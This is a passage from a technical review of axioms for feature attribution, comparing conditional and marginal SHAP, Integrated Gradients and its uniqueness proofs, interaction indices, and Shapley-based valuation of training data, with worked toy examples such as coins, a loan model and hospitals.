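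Estimating conditional averages is also difficult, because each coalition needs its own. The obvious method is to average over the training examples that match the input on the known features. But when features are measured precisely, often no other example matches the input on even one of them. The first feature to join the coalition then always identifies the input and gets all the credit. Every feature joins first equally often, so they all receive equal attributions whatever the model does. Sundararajan and Najmi found that adding a tiny amount of noise to the diabetes data made all ten attributions identical. Counting near matches avoids this, but the result then depends on how near a match must be.

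Estimation has since improved. *Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models* (Olsen and Christensen, 2026) estimates each conditional average with TabPFN, a network pre-trained on more than 100 million artificial data sets that needs no further training for this task. TabPFN was the most accurate method in most of the paper's comparisons and only slightly worse than the best in the rest. This makes conditional attributions more practical, but it has no bearing on whether they are the right quantity to estimate.

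Janzing and colleagues had already raised that objection to earlier attempts at better estimates. Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP with the conditional average. But *shapr* (2025), a paper on software for conditional Shapley values, explains that their estimation method computes the marginal average, which they had justified as an approximation that assumes independent features. Researchers who wanted the conditional average saw this as an error to correct, while Janzing and colleagues thought the marginal average was right and the definition was wrong.

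### Axioms for the value function

Shapley's axioms leave the value function open, but additional axioms can determine it. For the baseline version, Sundararajan and Najmi kept linearity, symmetry and their model-based dummy axiom, and added two more. One requires that a feature's attribution stay the same when its units change, such as from Celsius to Fahrenheit. The other requires that if raising a feature never lowers the output, raising it never lowers its attribution either. Along with some technical conditions, these axioms single out the Shapley value of the baseline game.

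The theorem excludes the conditional version mainly by assuming the model-based dummy axiom, which that version's defenders reject. Chen and colleagues don't accept the axiom as a general requirement, because it would give no credit to a gene that Lasso happened to drop. Applying the theorem also requires choosing a baseline. For the coins, a baseline of two tails gives attributions of 1 and 0, while a baseline of two heads gives 0 and 0. Sundararajan and Najmi consider this freedom useful because a lender, for example, could use the applicant's own age in the baseline so that only things the applicant can change receive credit. They admit that in some situations no baseline is clearly better than another.

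Yeh and colleagues instead wrote axioms for the value function itself, hoping to respect both the model and the data. Their most distinctive axiom is robustness, which limits how much the value function can change when the model changes only where data are rare. They prove that seven axioms together allow only one value function: the model's output multiplied by the probability density of the input, with absent features taken from a baseline. In their census experiment, retraining the network reduced this method's attribution for sex only slightly.

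For the coins, with tails as the baseline, a mixed pair has probability zero, so either coin alone has a value of zero. Together their value is the model's output of 1 times the pair's probability of 0.5, and each coin gets 0.25. The unused coin gets credit again because this system's dummy axiom covers only features that are irrelevant to both the model and the data. The attributions also no longer add up to the change in the model's output, which is 1. They add up to a quantity that depends on both output and probability, so the total is smaller for an unusual applicant than for a typical applicant with the same score. The new axioms select a single value function, but someone who wants to know where a score came from has good reason to reject them.

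*Reliable Explanations or Random Noise?* adds an axiom about redundancy. As two features become indistinguishable, their explanations should converge, which typically means their attributions should match in the limit. The paper proves that Shapley explanations violate this axiom in general. In the coin example, the axiom requires equal credit for both coins. The model-based dummy axiom gives the second coin zero, so the first must get zero too, but completeness requires the two to sum to 0.5. No attribution can satisfy all three axioms, so adding the redundancy axiom cannot reconcile the two sides, who would still disagree about which axiom to give up.

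Causal knowledge can sometimes decide between the marginal and conditional versions. *Causal Shapley Values* (2020) also considers setting a feature to a value, but in the world instead of in the program's input fields. If turning over the second coin also turns over the first, setting the second to heads determines the output, and each coin gets 0.25. If the coins match only because of a common cause, setting the second has no effect on the first, so the first gets 0.5 and the second gets 0. In general, the method agrees with the marginal version when a common cause explains the correlation and with the conditional version when the features influence each other. This gives a principled reason for each answer, but it requires causal facts that the model and its data may not contain. It also measures the effect of changing the applicant's circumstances, whereas Janzing and colleagues measure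 the effect of changing the entries on the form.

More recent work tends to treat the value function as a choice for the analyst. *Beyond Shapley Values* (2025) recommends choosing the quantity to explain first, then a value function for it, and then a rule for dividing the total. Under this approach, several value functions can be valid for the same quantity. The advice is sensible, but following it means no longer expecting axioms to determine the value function.

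Researchers in 2026 disagree about which version is the norm. Olsen and Christensen write that the conditional version "has become standard". Whitehouse, Sawarni and Syrgkanis (2026), in *Statistical Inference and Learning for Shapley Additive Explanations (SHAP)*, write that the marginal perspective "has proven dominant", and note that the most common software uses it. *Semiparametric Inference for Conditional Shapley Feature Importance* (2026) reports that recent releases of TreeSHAP, a widely used implementation for tree models, use the marginal version by default. For many users, a software default now determines which version they get. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) calls the link between model and game "a source of controversy", almost the same words Chen and colleagues used six years earlier.

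Whitehouse and colleagues also blur the distinction between the model and the data by applying the marginal average to the true relationship between the features and the outcome, which they estimate from data, instead of to a trained model. Their attributions describe the world but still assign zero to any feature that plays no part in that relationship.

### Choosing features by their Shapley values

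The value function is much less controversial in some tasks, such as feature selection. An analyst who wants a model with only a few features can define the value of a set of features as the performance of a model that uses just that set. Analysts commonly compute the Shapley values of this game and keep the features that score highest. In *Shapley values for feature selection*, Fryer, Strümke and Nguyen (2021) use small invented games to show that this procedure can fail even when the value of each set is not in doubt.

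In one game, features 2 and 3 each score 7 alone and still score 7 together. Feature 1 scores 0 alone but raises the score to 10 when it joins either or both of the others. The Shapley values of features 1, 2 and 3 are 2, 4 and 4. An analyst who keeps the top two features gets a model that scores 7, although feature 1 with either of the others would score 10. Feature 1's score of 0 alone lowers its Shapley value, but that score does not matter to someone who plans to use two features.

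In another game, three passengers share a taxi along one route. Their individual fares are 3, 7 and 10, and any group pays the fare to its furthest stop. The Shapley values are 1, 3 and 6, which is a reasonable way to split the bill. If the passengers were features and the fares were performance scores, the third feature alone would achieve the maximum score, so the other two would be unnecessary. They would still have positive Shapley values because each can improve the score when the third is absent.

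Fryer and colleagues connect these failures to the axioms. Completeness and linearity make the Shapley value an average over all possible sets of features, including sets that nobody would choose. When the criterion penalises a model for its size, the full model may score worse than a smaller one, and completeness then makes the attributions add up to the wrong total. Symmetry gives near-duplicates nearly equal credit, so both can rank highly even though the second adds almost nothing. Sharing credit among correlated features was the advantage of the conditional version in the search for leukaemia genes, but it is a defect for an analyst who wants a small model.

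The exact calculation is also unnecessary for this task, because an analyst who has the score of every set of features can pick the best set.

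## Integrated Gradients and its uniqueness claims

SHAP needs a rule for what a model outputs when some features are missing. Integrated Gradients instead keeps every feature, moves them all gradually from the baseline to the actual input, and adds up the model's gradient along the way. Sundararajan and colleagues designed it to satisfy two axioms that earlier methods for neural networks violated, and argued that it was the only suitable method of its kind. That argument had two gaps, which later papers closed by adding axioms.

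### Two axioms and the methods they exclude

The plain gradient violates the sensitivity axiom, which requires giving some credit to any feature that changes the output on its own. The one-feature counterexample from the introduction is f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x), with a baseline of 0 and an input of 2, where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves the rest unchanged.

Implementation invariance requires two networks to get the same attributions if they give the same output for every input. Training can arrive at different parameters that compute the same function, and Sundararajan and colleagues think an explanation should not depend on which ones it happens to find. Their example uses two networks:

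- f(x₁, x₂) = ReLU(ReLU(x₁) − 1 − ReLU(x₂))
- g(x₁, x₂) = ReLU(ReLU(x₁ − 1) − ReLU(x₂))

The networks differ only in that g subtracts the 1 earlier, which never changes the output. Both output 1 at the input (3, 1) and 0 at the baseline (0, 0). DeepLIFT still explains them differently, because it passes credit backwards in proportion to how far each unit has moved from its baseline value. In f, the outer ReLU's input rises by 2 (from −1 to 1) but its output rises by only 1, so DeepLIFT halves the contributions of 3 and −1 to get 1.5 and −0.5. In g, the inner ReLU has already reduced the contribution of x₁ to 2, and the outer ReLU's output rises as much as its input, so the attributions are 2 and −1. Integrated Gradients gives 1.5 and −0.5 for both networks because it depends only on the gradient of the whole function.

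Deep SHAP, a version of SHAP for neural networks, has the same fault because it applies the Shapley value layer by layer. Sundararajan and Najmi consider a model that multiplies three features, each of which is 1 in the input and 0 in the baseline. If the network multiplies x₁ and x₂ first, the attributions are 1/4, 1/4 and 1/2. If it multiplies x₂ and x₃ first, they are 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4. Applying the Shapley value to the whole model gives each feature 1/3.

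Implementation invariance is suitable for explaining a function, but an explanation of how a particular network computes its output must be able to differ between two networks that compute the same function.

### Adding up the gradient

For an input x and a baseline x′, the attribution for feature i is

IGᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂f/∂xᵢ (x′ + t(x − x′)) dt.

As t goes from 0 to 1, the point x′ + t(x − x′) moves along a straight line from the baseline to the input. The integral is the average gradient for feature i along that line, and the method multiplies it by the distance the feature moves. In the one-feature example, the gradient is 1 for the first half of the line and 0 for the second half, so the average is 1/2. The feature moves by 2, so its attribution is 1, the whole change in output. The attribution describes the whole line, not the model's behaviour near the input, where small changes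 to x have no effect. Bilodeau and colleagues proved that complete and linear methods in general have this limitation.

In practice, a program computes the gradient at evenly spaced points and averages the results. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 points usually bring the answer within 5% of the exact integral, although they used 100 to 1,000 for a translation network. If the attributions do not add up to the change in output, as completeness requires, the program needs more points. The Shapley value takes much more computation for images, since adding 10,000 pixels in even one order takes 10,000 runs of the model.

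The method satisfies completeness by the fundamental theorem of calculus, applied along the line. It is linear because the gradient of a sum is the sum of the gradients, and it satisfies the dummy axiom because an unused feature has a gradient of zero. It also preserves symmetry, meaning that two features get equal attributions if swapping them never changes the output and they have equal values in the input and equal values in the baseline.

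The completeness proof requires the gradient to exist along almost all of the line. Lerma and Lucas (2021), in *Symmetry-Preserving Paths in Integrated Gradients*, pointed out that this can fail for a function such as max(x₁, x₂), which has no gradient where the two features are equal. The loan model, min(income, credit history), has the same problem. For an applicant with equal points for both, the two features are equal along the whole line, so Integrated Gradients is undefined.

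### Other paths and the link to cost sharing

The straight line is one of many paths from the baseline to the input. A path method adds up the gradient along a chosen path, and every such method satisfies completeness, linearity, the dummy axiom and implementation invariance. Lerma and Lucas illustrate the choice with the model x₁x₂, a baseline of (0, 0) and an input of (1, 1). If we draw the path inside a square with these corners, the area below it is the attribution for x₁ and the area above it is the attribution for x₂. The two always add up to 1. The straight line divides the square in half, but other paths can divide it in any proportion.

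Economists had studied these methods as ways to share costs. In their version, f is the cost of a joint project, the features are the participants' demands, and the attributions are their shares of that cost. Integrated Gradients corresponds to a method that Robert Aumann and Lloyd Shapley published in 1974.

The Shapley value with a single baseline also follows paths, but it moves one feature at a time and averages over all orders. Sundararajan and Najmi relate the two methods by dividing each feature's change into many small steps and computing the Shapley value with every step as a separate player. Each order of adding the steps traces a staircase from the baseline to the input, and as the steps shrink, the staircases concentrate around the straight line. For a smooth model, the total credit for each feature's steps approaches its Integrated Gradients attribution. Integrated Gradients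 is therefore also a Shapley value, but its players are small steps rather than whole features.

### A product that the methods divide differently

The model f = x₁x₂² computes the volume of a box with a square base from its height x₁ and the width of its base x₂. With a baseline of (0, 0) and an input of (1, 1), the two features divide a volume of 1. Both features equal t along the straight line from baseline to input, where t goes from 0 to 1. The gradient for height is x₂² = t², which averages 1/3, and the gradient for width is 2x₁x₂ = 2t², which averages 2/3. These averages are the Integrated Gradients attributions. With the same baseline, the Shapley value is 1/2 for each feature, as in the loan example, because the volume stays at zero until both features have changed from 0 to 1.

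Integrated Gradients and the Shapley value are both complete and linear, satisfy the dummy axiom and preserve symmetry. Symmetry preservation does not apply to this model, because swapping height and width changes the volume of most boxes. Shapley's original symmetry axiom does apply, because it concerns only the game, which consists of the model's outputs at (0, 0), (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1). Height and width are interchangeable in those four cases. The model x₁x₂ has the same four outputs, so the Shapley value gives it the same attributions as the box model, whereas Integrated Gradients also depends on how each model behaves between those points.

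Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2025), in *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method*, consider this an advantage. For a model such as x₁¹⁰⁰x₂ with a baseline of zero, Integrated Gradients gives x₁ 100/101 of the total. They call the Shapley value's equal split naive. But Integrated Gradients also makes the credit depend on how the inputs are defined. If the box model took the area of the base as its input instead of the width, it would multiply area by height, and Integrated Gradients would give each 1/2. The credit for height would rise from 1/3 to 1/2 even though the box and its volume were the same, while the Shapley value for height would remain 1/2 of the total.

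Integrated Gradients and the Shapley value also each satisfy an axiom that the other violates. Integrated Gradients satisfies proportionality, which requires that if a model depends only on the sum of its features and the baseline is zero, attributions are proportional to the features' values. For (x₁ + x₂)³ at (5, 1), it divides the output of 216 into 180 and 36, a ratio of 5 to 1. The Shapley value divides it into 170 and 46. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn admit that proportionality looks more sensible for investors who put money into a common fund than for the features of a model.

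Integrated Gradients violates demand monotonicity, which requires that if raising a feature never lowers the output, raising it must not lower the feature's attribution. The loan applicant with 1 point for income and 3 for credit history has a score of 1, and Integrated Gradients credits all of it to income. If income rises to 4 points, the score rises to 3. Credit history is now the lower figure along the whole line, so it gets all 3 points of credit and income gets none. An applicant comparing the two explanations could conclude that the extra income had not helped. The Shapley value for income, by contrast, rises from 1/2 to 3/2.

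The attribution for income also changes abruptly, dropping from almost 3 to 0 as income passes 3 points. Lundstrom, Huang and Razaviyayn (2022), in *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method*, prove that there may be no limit on how fast attributions change with the input when a network uses ReLU or max functions. There is a limit if the model's gradient changes gradually.

### The uniqueness argument and its repairs

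Sundararajan and colleagues argued for uniqueness in two steps. They cited Eric Friedman's 2004 theorem about cost sharing to show that only path methods satisfy completeness, linearity, the dummy axiom and implementation invariance. They then offered a proof that the straight line is the only path that preserves symmetry.

Lerma and Lucas found that the symmetry proof covers only a special case. The axiom restricts the path only when two features have the same baseline value and the same input value. It allows any path for the applicant with 1 point for income and 3 for credit history. They constructed a family of paths that are straight when the axiom applies and generally curved when it does not. They called their counterexample artificial and saw no reason to stop using straight lines. But *Guided Integrated Gradients* (2021) proposes an adaptive path that reduces noise in the attributions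 and proves that it preserves symmetry, so the axiom also fails to exclude a method that people might want to use.

In 2022, Lundstrom and colleagues showed that Friedman's theorem does not apply to neural networks. It assumes that larger demands never reduce the cost and that nobody pays a negative share. A network's output can fall as a feature rises, so its attributions have to be negative in some cases. Their counterexample uses the model x₁x₂ with a baseline of (0, 0) and an input of (1, 0), and the path goes the long way round:

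1. It raises x₂ from 0 to 1 while x₁ is 0, which changes nothing.
2. It raises x₁ from 0 to 1, which adds 1 to the output, so x₁ gets 1.
3. It lowers x₂ back to 0, which takes 1 away, so x₂ gets −1.

The attributions, 1 and −1, sum to the change in output, which is zero, and the method satisfies all four axioms. But x₂ has the same value in the input and the baseline, and raising either feature never lowers the output. A path on which no feature reverses direction therefore could not give a negative attribution here, and neither could an average over such paths.

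The repair is an axiom called non-decreasing positivity, which says that no attribution may be negative if the output never falls as features move from the baseline towards the input. Lundstrom and colleagues prove that a method satisfies this axiom, completeness, linearity and the dummy axiom exactly when it is an average over paths that never backtrack. The proof adds a linear model steep enough that the output never falls, applies Friedman's theorem to the sum, and then uses linearity to subtract the linear model's attributions. The result holds for smooth models and, with a technical condition, for networks that use ReLU or max. It remains open whether every method that satisfies the original four axioms is an average over paths if the paths may backtrack.

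Sundararajan and Najmi's uniqueness theorem for Integrated Gradients, which also borrowed from cost sharing, had the same gap. Their proof for the Shapley value with a baseline relies on the same step.

The Shapley value is also an average over paths, so singling out Integrated Gradients requires further axioms. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn give four sets of such axioms in a paper that first appeared as a preprint in 2023.

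| Methods under consideration | Axioms that only Integrated Gradients satisfies |
|---|---|
| Those that follow a single path without backtracking | Symmetry preservation and affine scale invariance (attributions do not depend on the units) |
| All methods that use a baseline | Completeness, linearity, non-decreasing positivity, affine scale invariance and proportionality |
| All methods that use a baseline | Completeness, linearity, the dummy axiom and symmetric monotonicity |
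| All methods that use a baseline, for very smooth models | A fixed rule for dividing products of powers, and a continuity condition |

Affine scale invariance closes the gap that Lerma and Lucas found. A change of units can turn any baseline into (0, 0) and any input that differs from it in both features into (1, 1). The two features are then equal at both the baseline and the input, so symmetry forces the path to be straight.

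Symmetric monotonicity compares features by their attribution per unit of change. If one feature's gradient is never greater than another's, its attribution per unit cannot be greater either, even when the two features belong to different models. In (x₁ + x₂)³ both features have the same gradient everywhere, so they must receive the same attribution per unit, which again gives 180 and 36. For networks with ReLU, the theorem also needs non-decreasing positivity or a reworded version of the monotonicity axiom.

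These theorems are sound, but each relies on an assumption that a supporter of the Shapley value can reject. Restricting methods to a single path excludes the Shapley value from the start, and the main argument for the restriction is that one path takes less computation. The rule for products requires shares of 1/3 and 2/3 for x₁x₂², which is the point in dispute. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn think it "unlikely that there is a single best attribution method" and suggest using the distinctive axioms to recognise situations that suit Integrated Gradients.

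### Black pixels on a black baseline

All of these theorems take the baseline as given. For image networks, Sundararajan and colleagues recommend a black image as the baseline. But the formula multiplies the average gradient by xᵢ − x′ᵢ, which is then zero for every black pixel in the input. Lundstrom and colleagues give the example of a network that recognises a blackbird, where the black feathers receive zero attribution however much the network relies on them.

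The axioms cannot help choose a baseline, as a picture with two pixels shows. One pixel is white sky, with brightness 1, and the other is a black bird, with brightness 0. The model outputs the sky's brightness minus the bird's, which is 1. A black baseline gives the sky an attribution of 1 and the bird 0, while a white baseline gives the sky 0 and the bird 1. Completeness holds in both cases, and because the model is linear, the Shapley value gives the same attributions as Integrated Gradients for each baseline.

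Sundararajan and colleagues advise choosing a baseline that conveys no signal and has an output near zero. A near-zero output is not enough by itself, because someone could imperceptibly alter a picture of a microscope so that the network's score for "elephant" is zero, and traces of that picture could then show up in the explanation. But in the two-pixel example, black and white each meet both conditions. Sundararajan and colleagues accept that an image of random noise would also qualify, and they favour black partly because it may give cleaner pictures of edges.

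One response is to average over several baselines. A TensorFlow tutorial averages the results for black and white baselines, which would give the bird and the sky 1/2 each. The Expected Gradients method averages over images from the training data. Lundstrom and colleagues show that versions of the axioms hold for any distribution of baselines, with attributions that sum to the output minus the average output over the baselines, so the axioms do not determine which distribution to use either. *FRInGe* (2026) describes later proposals that construct sets of baselines or weight the candidates, and notes that different baselines can still produce "qualitatively different explanations".

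The choice of baseline has a large effect on measured performance. *Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution* (2026) reports a test on 500 photographs, using a metric that is higher when an explanation ranks influential pixels highly. Integrated Gradients scored 0.16 with an all-zero image as the baseline, 0.27 with an image of average colour and 0.30 with a blurred copy of the input. The paper's own method, which follows a different path, scored between 0.31 and 0.35 with all three. This suggests that a better path can reduce the dependence on the baseline. The test does not establish which baseline is right, because computing the metric also requires choosing what to replace pixels with. A blurred baseline also has the drawback that pixels in smooth areas get almost no credit, because blurring barely changes them.

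Some researchers now use more than one baseline. *Comparing Post-Hoc Explainable AI Methods for Interpreting Black-Box EEG Models* (2026), a study of networks that detect depression from brain recordings, used both a flat signal, which represents the absence of any recording, and random noise with the same mean and variance as the training data but without its patterns over time.

Other fields have no obvious equivalent of a blank image. *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression* (2026) applies Integrated Gradients to a model of a simple chaotic system, with the system's average state as the baseline. All the variables appear unimportant when the system is near the centre of its range, as expected when the input is close to the baseline. For weather and climate models, the paper suggests using the usual conditions for the time of year, a reference forecast or another forecast from the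 same set, depending on the aim. It regards an explicit baseline as a potential advantage because it makes clear which question the explanation answers. Comparing a forecast with the usual conditions for the date can help explain why it is unusual for the season, while comparing it with another forecast can help explain why the two disagree.

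## Rival axioms for interactions between features and for training data

An attribution that gives each feature one number cannot show whether two features matter separately or only together. In the loan example, where the gain requires both features, the Shapley value gives them half a point each. It would give the same result if the lender added half a point for each feature separately. Interaction indices distinguish these cases by scoring groups of features as well as single ones, usually up to a maximum size such as pairs.

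The basic measure of interaction between features i and j compares what the pair adds with what each adds separately, when the features in some set T are already present:

Δᵢⱼ(T) = v(T ∪ {i, j}) − v(T ∪ {i}) − v(T ∪ {j}) + v(T).

This value is 1 for the loan model and 0 for the lender who adds half points. With more than two features, the value can vary with T, so an index needs a rule for combining the values into one score.

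### Three ways to fill the gap

Shapley's axioms extend easily to pairs of features, but they then no longer determine the scores uniquely. Completeness, for example, now requires the scores of all the features and pairs to add up to the total. Suppose a model outputs 1 when all three of its features are present and 0 otherwise. Symmetry gives every feature the same score, a, and every pair the same score, b. Completeness requires 3a + 3b = 1, and the other axioms add no further constraint, so a can be any number. If only single features get scores, the equation is 3a = 1, so a must be 1/3.

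Game theorists had already proposed one way to choose. Roubens and Grabisch (1999), in *An axiomatic approach to the concept of interaction among players*, used a recursive axiom, which derives the scores of pairs from those of single players. The score for i and j is the Shapley value that i would have if j were always present, minus the value it would have if j were always absent. In the three-feature model, fixing feature 3 as present leaves features 1 and 2 to share the output, so feature 1 gets 1/2. Without feature 3 it gets nothing, so the pair scores 1/2. Single features keep their Shapley values of 1/3. The result is the Shapley interaction index, whose score for a pair is

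Σ [|T|! (n − |T| − 2)! / (n − 1)!] × Δᵢⱼ(T),

where the sum runs over all sets T that contain neither i nor j. It violates completeness, since the six scores add up to 2½.

Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and Agarwal (2019), in *The Shapley Taylor Interaction Index*, restored completeness and replaced the recursive axiom with one they call interaction distribution. It applies to models that consist of a single interaction among some group of features. Any smaller group inside that one must score zero, unless it has the maximum size that the explanation allows. Single features therefore score 0 in the three-feature model, and the pairs share the output equally. In general, a single feature scores what it adds on its own, and a pair scores

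(2/n) × Σ Δᵢⱼ(T) / C(n − 1, |T|).

*Faith-Shap* (Tsai, Yeh and Ravikumar, 2022) added a requirement of faithfulness instead. The scores of all the features and pairs inside a coalition should add up to a number close to the coalition's value, so the scores must minimise a weighted sum of squared errors over all coalitions. Tsai and colleagues prove that only one index of this kind satisfies the four extended Shapley axioms, and its weights are the ones that Kernel SHAP uses. In the three-feature model, coalitions of one and two features have equal weight, so the scores must minimise 3a² + 3(2a + b)² while 3a + 3b = 1, which gives a = −1/6 and b = 1/2.

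| Index | Axiom that singles it out | Each feature | Each pair | Sum of all six scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley interaction index | Recursion | 1/3 | 1/2 | 2½ |
| Shapley-Taylor index | Interaction distribution | 0 | 1/3 | 1 |
| Faith-Shap | Faithfulness | −1/6 | 1/2 | 1 |

Faith-Shap reproduces the model more closely than Shapley-Taylor. The true output is 0 for both one feature and two. Faith-Shap's scores predict −1/6 for one feature and 1/6 for two, while the Shapley-Taylor scores predict 0 and 1/3. The total squared error of Shapley-Taylor is therefore twice that of Faith-Shap.

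### Where each index misleads

Tsai and colleagues illustrate the weakness of the Shapley-Taylor index with eleven people working on a task. One person alone earns nothing. A larger group earns 1 for each member, minus 0.1 for each pair of members, because some pairs work badly together. All eleven earn 5.5. The Shapley-Taylor index gives each person 0, because a lone worker earns nothing, so the 55 pairs must share the 5.5. Each pair gets +0.1, even though the earnings formula subtracts 0.1 for each pair. Faith-Shap gives each person 0.95 and each pair −0.091, close to the 1 and −0.1 in the formula.

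Faith-Shap is open to a different objection, which Dhamdhere and colleagues had already raised against the Shapley interaction index. Subtracting half of each pair's score from each of its two features corrects that index's total, but they objected that the features' scores can then turn negative even when every feature helps. In the three-feature model, this correction gives 1/3 − 1/2 = −1/6, the same score that Faith-Shap gives. A user who saw that score could conclude that the feature lowers the output, which no feature in this model ever does.

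They also found it odd that the Shapley interaction index gives every pair of voters 0 in a three-person majority vote, even though any two votes decide the result. Faith-Shap also gives every pair 0, and it gives each voter 1/3. The Shapley-Taylor index gives each pair 1/3 and each voter 0.

Each index has a valid uniqueness theorem, so the dispute is about which axiom to add. Tsai and colleagues call the recursive and distribution axioms less "natural" than Shapley's, but that is unlikely to persuade anyone who favors them. It is more useful to compare what the axioms are for. Recursion suits someone who wants to know how one feature's presence changes another's credit. Interaction distribution suits someone who wants a single feature's score to measure that feature's effect on its own. Faithfulness suits someone who wants a short summary that predicts the output for many combinations of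 features. The theorems let users choose between these aims without judging the resulting numbers by eye.

The interaction axioms leave open which value function to use. *Unifying Attribution-Based Explanations Using Functional Decomposition* (2024) points out that the Shapley-Taylor index also requires a choice between marginal and conditional averages, and that it satisfies the model-based dummy axiom only with marginal ones.

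### Credit for training examples

Researchers have also used the Shapley value to divide credit among a model's training examples. The players are the training examples, and v(S) is the performance of a model trained only on the examples in S, such as its accuracy on a separate validation set. Ghorbani and Zou (2019), in *What is your data worth?*, called the result Data Shapley. They were motivated partly by the proposal that people be compensated for their data, although they did not suggest paying exactly these amounts.

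The scores were useful for finding bad data. Ghorbani and Zou trained a skin lesion classifier on pictures from a web search and tested it on images that experts had labelled. Deleting the training examples with negative scores and giving more weight to those with high scores raised the classifier's accuracy from 29.6% to 37.8%.

The uniqueness proposition for Data Shapley has a gap like the one in Lundberg and Lee's theorem. It lists the dummy axiom, symmetry and linearity, but not completeness. Leave-one-out valuation, which scores an example by how much performance drops without it, also satisfies these three axioms, so the proposition is false as stated. Data Shapley is unique only if completeness is also an axiom, and later researchers argued that completeness should not be required.

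Kwon and Zou (2021), in *Beta Shapley*, point out that multiplying every score by the same positive number breaks completeness but leaves the ranking unchanged, and the ranking is all that anyone needs to find bad examples. Dropping completeness leaves a family of rules called semivalues. (The dummy axiom here is slightly stronger: an example that always adds the same amount must score that amount.) Every semivalue is a weighted average of an example's marginal contributions, with weights that depend only on the size of the set it joins. The best-known ones differ in where they put the weight:

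- Leave-one-out puts it all on the full training set.
- Data Shapley gives every size of set the same total weight.
- Beta Shapley has two settings that shift weight towards smaller or larger sets.
- Data Banzhaf gives every individual set the same weight, so medium sizes, which have the most sets, count most.

Kwon and Zou prefer small sets because one more example makes little difference to a model that already has many, and noise then hides the effect. They mislabelled 10% of the examples in several data sets of 200 examples each. When examples were added to sets of more than about 150, the average contributions of clean and mislabelled examples were too close to tell apart. Across 15 data sets, a version of Beta Shapley that favours small sets detected mislabelled examples with an average F1 score (a combination of precision and recall) of 0.458, compared with 0.411 for Data Shapley and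 0.178 for leave-one-out. But Data Shapley did best at choosing the worst examples to remove one by one from the full data set, as one might expect, since large sets matter more in that task.

*Data Banzhaf* (Wang and Jia, 2022) addresses a different kind of noise. Training a neural network twice on the same data gives two slightly different models, so v(S) varies from run to run. Wang and Jia define a semivalue's safety margin as the smallest disturbance to v that can reverse the ranking of two clearly distinguishable examples, and prove that no semivalue has a larger margin than Data Banzhaf. A disturbance can change a semivalue most where the weights are largest, and Data Banzhaf weights all subsets equally. When they repeated the valuation of a set of photographs with different random seeds, the average rank correlation between runs was 0.856 for Data Banzhaf and 0.038 for Data Shapley.

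A stable ranking is not necessarily more accurate. Data Banzhaf was best or joint best on 11 of 13 data sets when Wang and Jia used the scores to decide how often a network should see each example. They also report that it performed best overall at detecting mislabelled examples, but it came first on only six of the 13 data sets, and Data Shapley's average F1 score was slightly higher, at 0.35 against 0.33.

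Theorems show that, among semivalues, only Data Shapley satisfies completeness and Data Banzhaf has the largest safety margin. No such theorem fixes Beta Shapley's two settings, which Kwon and Zou compared by experiment. Because the methods differ over completeness, the choice between them depends on whether the task requires it. A company that divides a fixed payment among data providers needs shares that add up to the payment. Someone looking for labelling errors can give up completeness for less noise or a steadier ranking.

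### Choosing a training set

People also often use these scores to pick a small training set by keeping the highest-scoring examples. The evidence for this was mixed from the start, and Wang, Yang and colleagues (2024) explained why in *Rethinking Data Shapley for Data Selection Tasks*. They prove that if v can be any function, no procedure that uses only the Data Shapley scores can compare the value of two training sets more reliably than guessing. With 20 examples, v has more than a million values but there are only 20 scores, so very different functions can produce the same scores. The proof also covers leave-one-out and Data Banzhaf.

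Real learning algorithms do not produce every possible v, but the problem also arises in a plausible case. Suppose a validation set draws equally on three sources, A, B and C, and a model gets examples from a source right exactly when it has trained on data from that source. Three hospitals offer their data. In one scenario, each hospital has data from a different source. In another, hospitals 1 and 2 both have data from A and B, and hospital 3 has data from C. Every hospital has a Data Shapley score of 1/3 in both scenarios. For a buyer who can afford data from only two hospitals, the choice doesn't matter in the first scenario, because any two cover two-thirds of the validation set. In the second, hospitals 1 and 2 together cover two-thirds, while either of them with hospital 3 covers all of it.

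Other semivalues do not reliably help. The Data Banzhaf scores are also 1/3 throughout. A version of Beta Shapley that gives more weight to small sets does worse in the second scenario, because it ranks the two duplicates above hospital 3.

Wang and colleagues also identify conditions under which selecting examples by Data Shapley works. If replacing a bad example with a clean one never hurts the model, Data Shapley ranks the clean examples first, and keeping those is the best choice for a set of that size. Their experiments fit this account. On clean data, the highest-scoring examples did about as well as a random selection, and much worse than the best of 50,000 random selections. When many labels were wrong, they matched or beat the best random selection.

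Tian, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Is Data Shapley Not Better than Random in Data Selection?*, trace the failure on clean data to adding up scores. Validation accuracy averages over many validation examples, which may need different training data. Computing separate Data Shapley scores for each validation example shows which training examples help with it, but averaging the scores loses this information because, by linearity, the average is the original score. Their method, NASH, therefore combines the separate scores with a function that has diminishing returns, so that extra help with a validation example counts for less the more the selected data already help with it.

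In the second scenario, hospitals 1 and 2 each score 1/2 on source A and 1/2 on source B, and hospital 3 scores 1 on source C. Hospitals 1 and 2 together have totals of 1, 1 and 0 on the three sources, while hospitals 1 and 3 have 1/2, 1/2 and 1. Both sets of totals add up to 2, but if we take square roots first, as a simple example of diminishing returns, the sums are 2 and about 2.4, so the buyer correctly prefers hospitals 1 and 3.

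Tian and colleagues found that NASH beat both Data Shapley and random selection at every training set size they tested in their main experiments, which included fine-tuning language models. NASH also improved selection with Data Banzhaf, which did no better than random on its own. Data Banzhaf drops completeness, but that had not solved the problem, because every semivalue still gives each example a single score.

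## A proof that complete and linear attributions can be uninformative

Like Data Shapley scores, feature attributions can be the same for very different functions. Bilodeau and colleagues proved that if a method is complete and linear, its attributions may be no better than random guessing for working out how a model behaves near an input. The theorem covers both SHAP and Integrated Gradients.

### Reading an explanation as a hypothesis test

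Suppose a user sees only the attributions for an input x and has to decide which of two behaviours the model has near x. The user may want recourse, which is advice on which feature to change, and in which direction, to get a different decision. For example, an applicant might need to know whether slightly more income would raise or lower the score. Someone checking an image classifier for a spurious feature, such as a watermark, needs to know whether the output depends on it.

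The user applies some rule to the attributions, such as answering "raises" whenever the attribution for income is positive. The rule may involve chance. Bilodeau and colleagues judge it by two numbers:

- Sensitivity is the probability that the user answers "raises" when more income does raise the score, taking the model for which this probability is lowest.
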